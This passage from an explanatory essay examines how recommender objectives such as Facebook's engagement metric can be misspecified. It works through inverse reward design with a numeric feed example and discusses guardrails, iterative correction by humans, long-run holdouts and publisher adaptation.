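P(w) is the probability of w before the stated objective is known. φ(s) lists the average features of the system's behaviour in the designer's test environment when it follows s, so w · φ(s) is how good that behaviour is if w is the true objective. A large β means the designer is good at choosing objectives. Z(w) sums the same exponential term over every objective she could have chosen, so the result is relative to the alternatives.

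Suppose a designer tests a feed on friendly posts only. The two features of a post are its number of comments and its number of hostile remarks. In the test, the system can show a post with one comment or a post with none, and neither contains hostility. The designer can tell it to prefer more comments or fewer, and she chooses more. Assume that β is 2 and that three true objectives are equally likely beforehand. If comments are truly good, she would make this choice with a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 88%, whatever she thinks about hostility. If comments are truly bad, the probability is 12%. After launch, the system has to choose between a heated post with three comments and two hostile remarks, and a friendly post with one comment and none:

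| True weights (comments, hostility) | Probability given her choice | Heated post | Friendly post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 47% | 3 | 1 |
| 1, −2 | 47% | −1 | 1 |
| −1, 0 | 6% | −3 | −1 |
| **Average** | | **0.75** | **0.87** |

The stated objective favours the heated post by 3 to 1 when taken literally, but slightly favours the friendly one when treated as evidence. That slight advantage would disappear if the system had started from the assumption that hostility probably didn't matter. The two equal probabilities of 47% in the table show that the designer's choice contains no information about hostility, so the operator should ask people about hostile posts before letting the system choose among them. Until then, a cautious system could go by the worst case, which also favours the friendly post (−1 against −3).

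Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world where a robot learns to cross grass and dirt and later meets lava, which its designer never mentioned. A robot that combined the method with cautious planning did substantially better than one that optimized its reward as written. A feed with millions of posts is very different from this world, because nobody can list all the possible true objectives or say beforehand how likely each one is.

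Another difficulty is whose objective the method recovers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. At Facebook, the designers wanted both well-being and engagement. A system that reasoned perfectly from MSI's weights and the company's refusal to give up MSI might have concluded, largely correctly, that its designers wanted comments.

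### Limits, corrections and long tests

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies within their own model. One is to forbid the machine to change the attributes that the objective omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the recommender example, however, holding both diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 available units, so revenue and engagement quality stay at 1. If the feed had started with diversity and well-being at 5, the same limit would have allowed the other two to rise to 5, for the best possible total of 20. A strict limit therefore helps most when some units are unused, and it can otherwise block worthwhile trade-offs.

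Platforms apply a looser version through guardrails, which are measures that a product change may not worsen by more than a set amount. In Chang and colleagues' 2026 experiment on YouTube Shorts, the new value model raised the company's enjoyment metric without significantly changing the measures it monitors for harmful side effects. This result from a deployed system is encouraging, but it covers only 14 days and the harms YouTube monitors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves consider it difficult to protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

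The choice of guardrail also reflects who has the power to block a change. At Facebook, Stepanov's proposal to reduce the spread of false and divisive posts could go ahead only if it didn't materially reduce MSI. The company used its engagement measure as the guardrail and sought to reduce harm only within that limit.

The other remedy is to keep correcting the objective. At each step, the person has the machine slightly improve the attributes with the highest sensitivity, then reassesses. In the example, she would start with revenue and engagement quality and stop midway, when all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step is an improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too fast for her to react. Without the first assumption, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the machine off immediately. Frequent correction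 limits how far a system optimizes a flawed objective, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places their work among several proposals for doing so.

Facebook's experience suggests that the hard part is correcting a proxy quickly enough. Its surveys showed a problem within months of the launch in January 2018. A data scientist proposed limiting the spread of reshares in April 2019, but Facebook didn't make its first change to downstream MSI until a year later, and it began expanding its tests on political content only in August 2021. Publishers had changed what they wrote by the autumn of 2018, so a correction that took more than three years could not keep up with them.

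Fresh survey answers and labels help with this because they come from the current feed. They can reveal that the meaning of a comment has changed, which old data can't show. Milli and colleagues describe periodic retraining as a common response to strategic publishers, but cite research showing that it isn't always the best one. If a platform updates its weights every month, publishers can adapt every month too. The 2018 surveys are evidence that asking again can detect a failing proxy, but also that detection isn't enough, since the company kept the ranking largely as it was.

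Some losses are too small to notice one at a time. Suppose a platform's tests can't detect a fall in quality of less than 0.2%, and it launches 30 changes in a year that each lower quality by 0.15%. Every change passes, and quality ends the year 4.4% lower. A long-run holdout, a random group of users who keep the old ranking throughout, would reveal the total. The holdout's length matters because effects can reverse over time. When Facebook removed quality terms from the ranking, users' activity first rose and later fell. The Bluesky experiment's eight weeks might have been too short to catch such a reversal.

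A holdout doesn't measure the harm a ranking change causes by altering what publishers write. Suppose MSI raised the share of hostile posts in people's feeds from 10% to 17%, with 5 points of the rise coming from publishers who wrote more of them and 2 from the ranking. The group with the old ranking would also see the publishers' new posts, so its share would rise to 15%. The comparison would show a difference of 2 points and miss the other 5. To measure those, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole countries or separate groups of publishers and compare what the publishers produce. Milli and colleagues note that such tests are complicated, because publishers in different groups compete for the same users and one group's posts affect the other's results.
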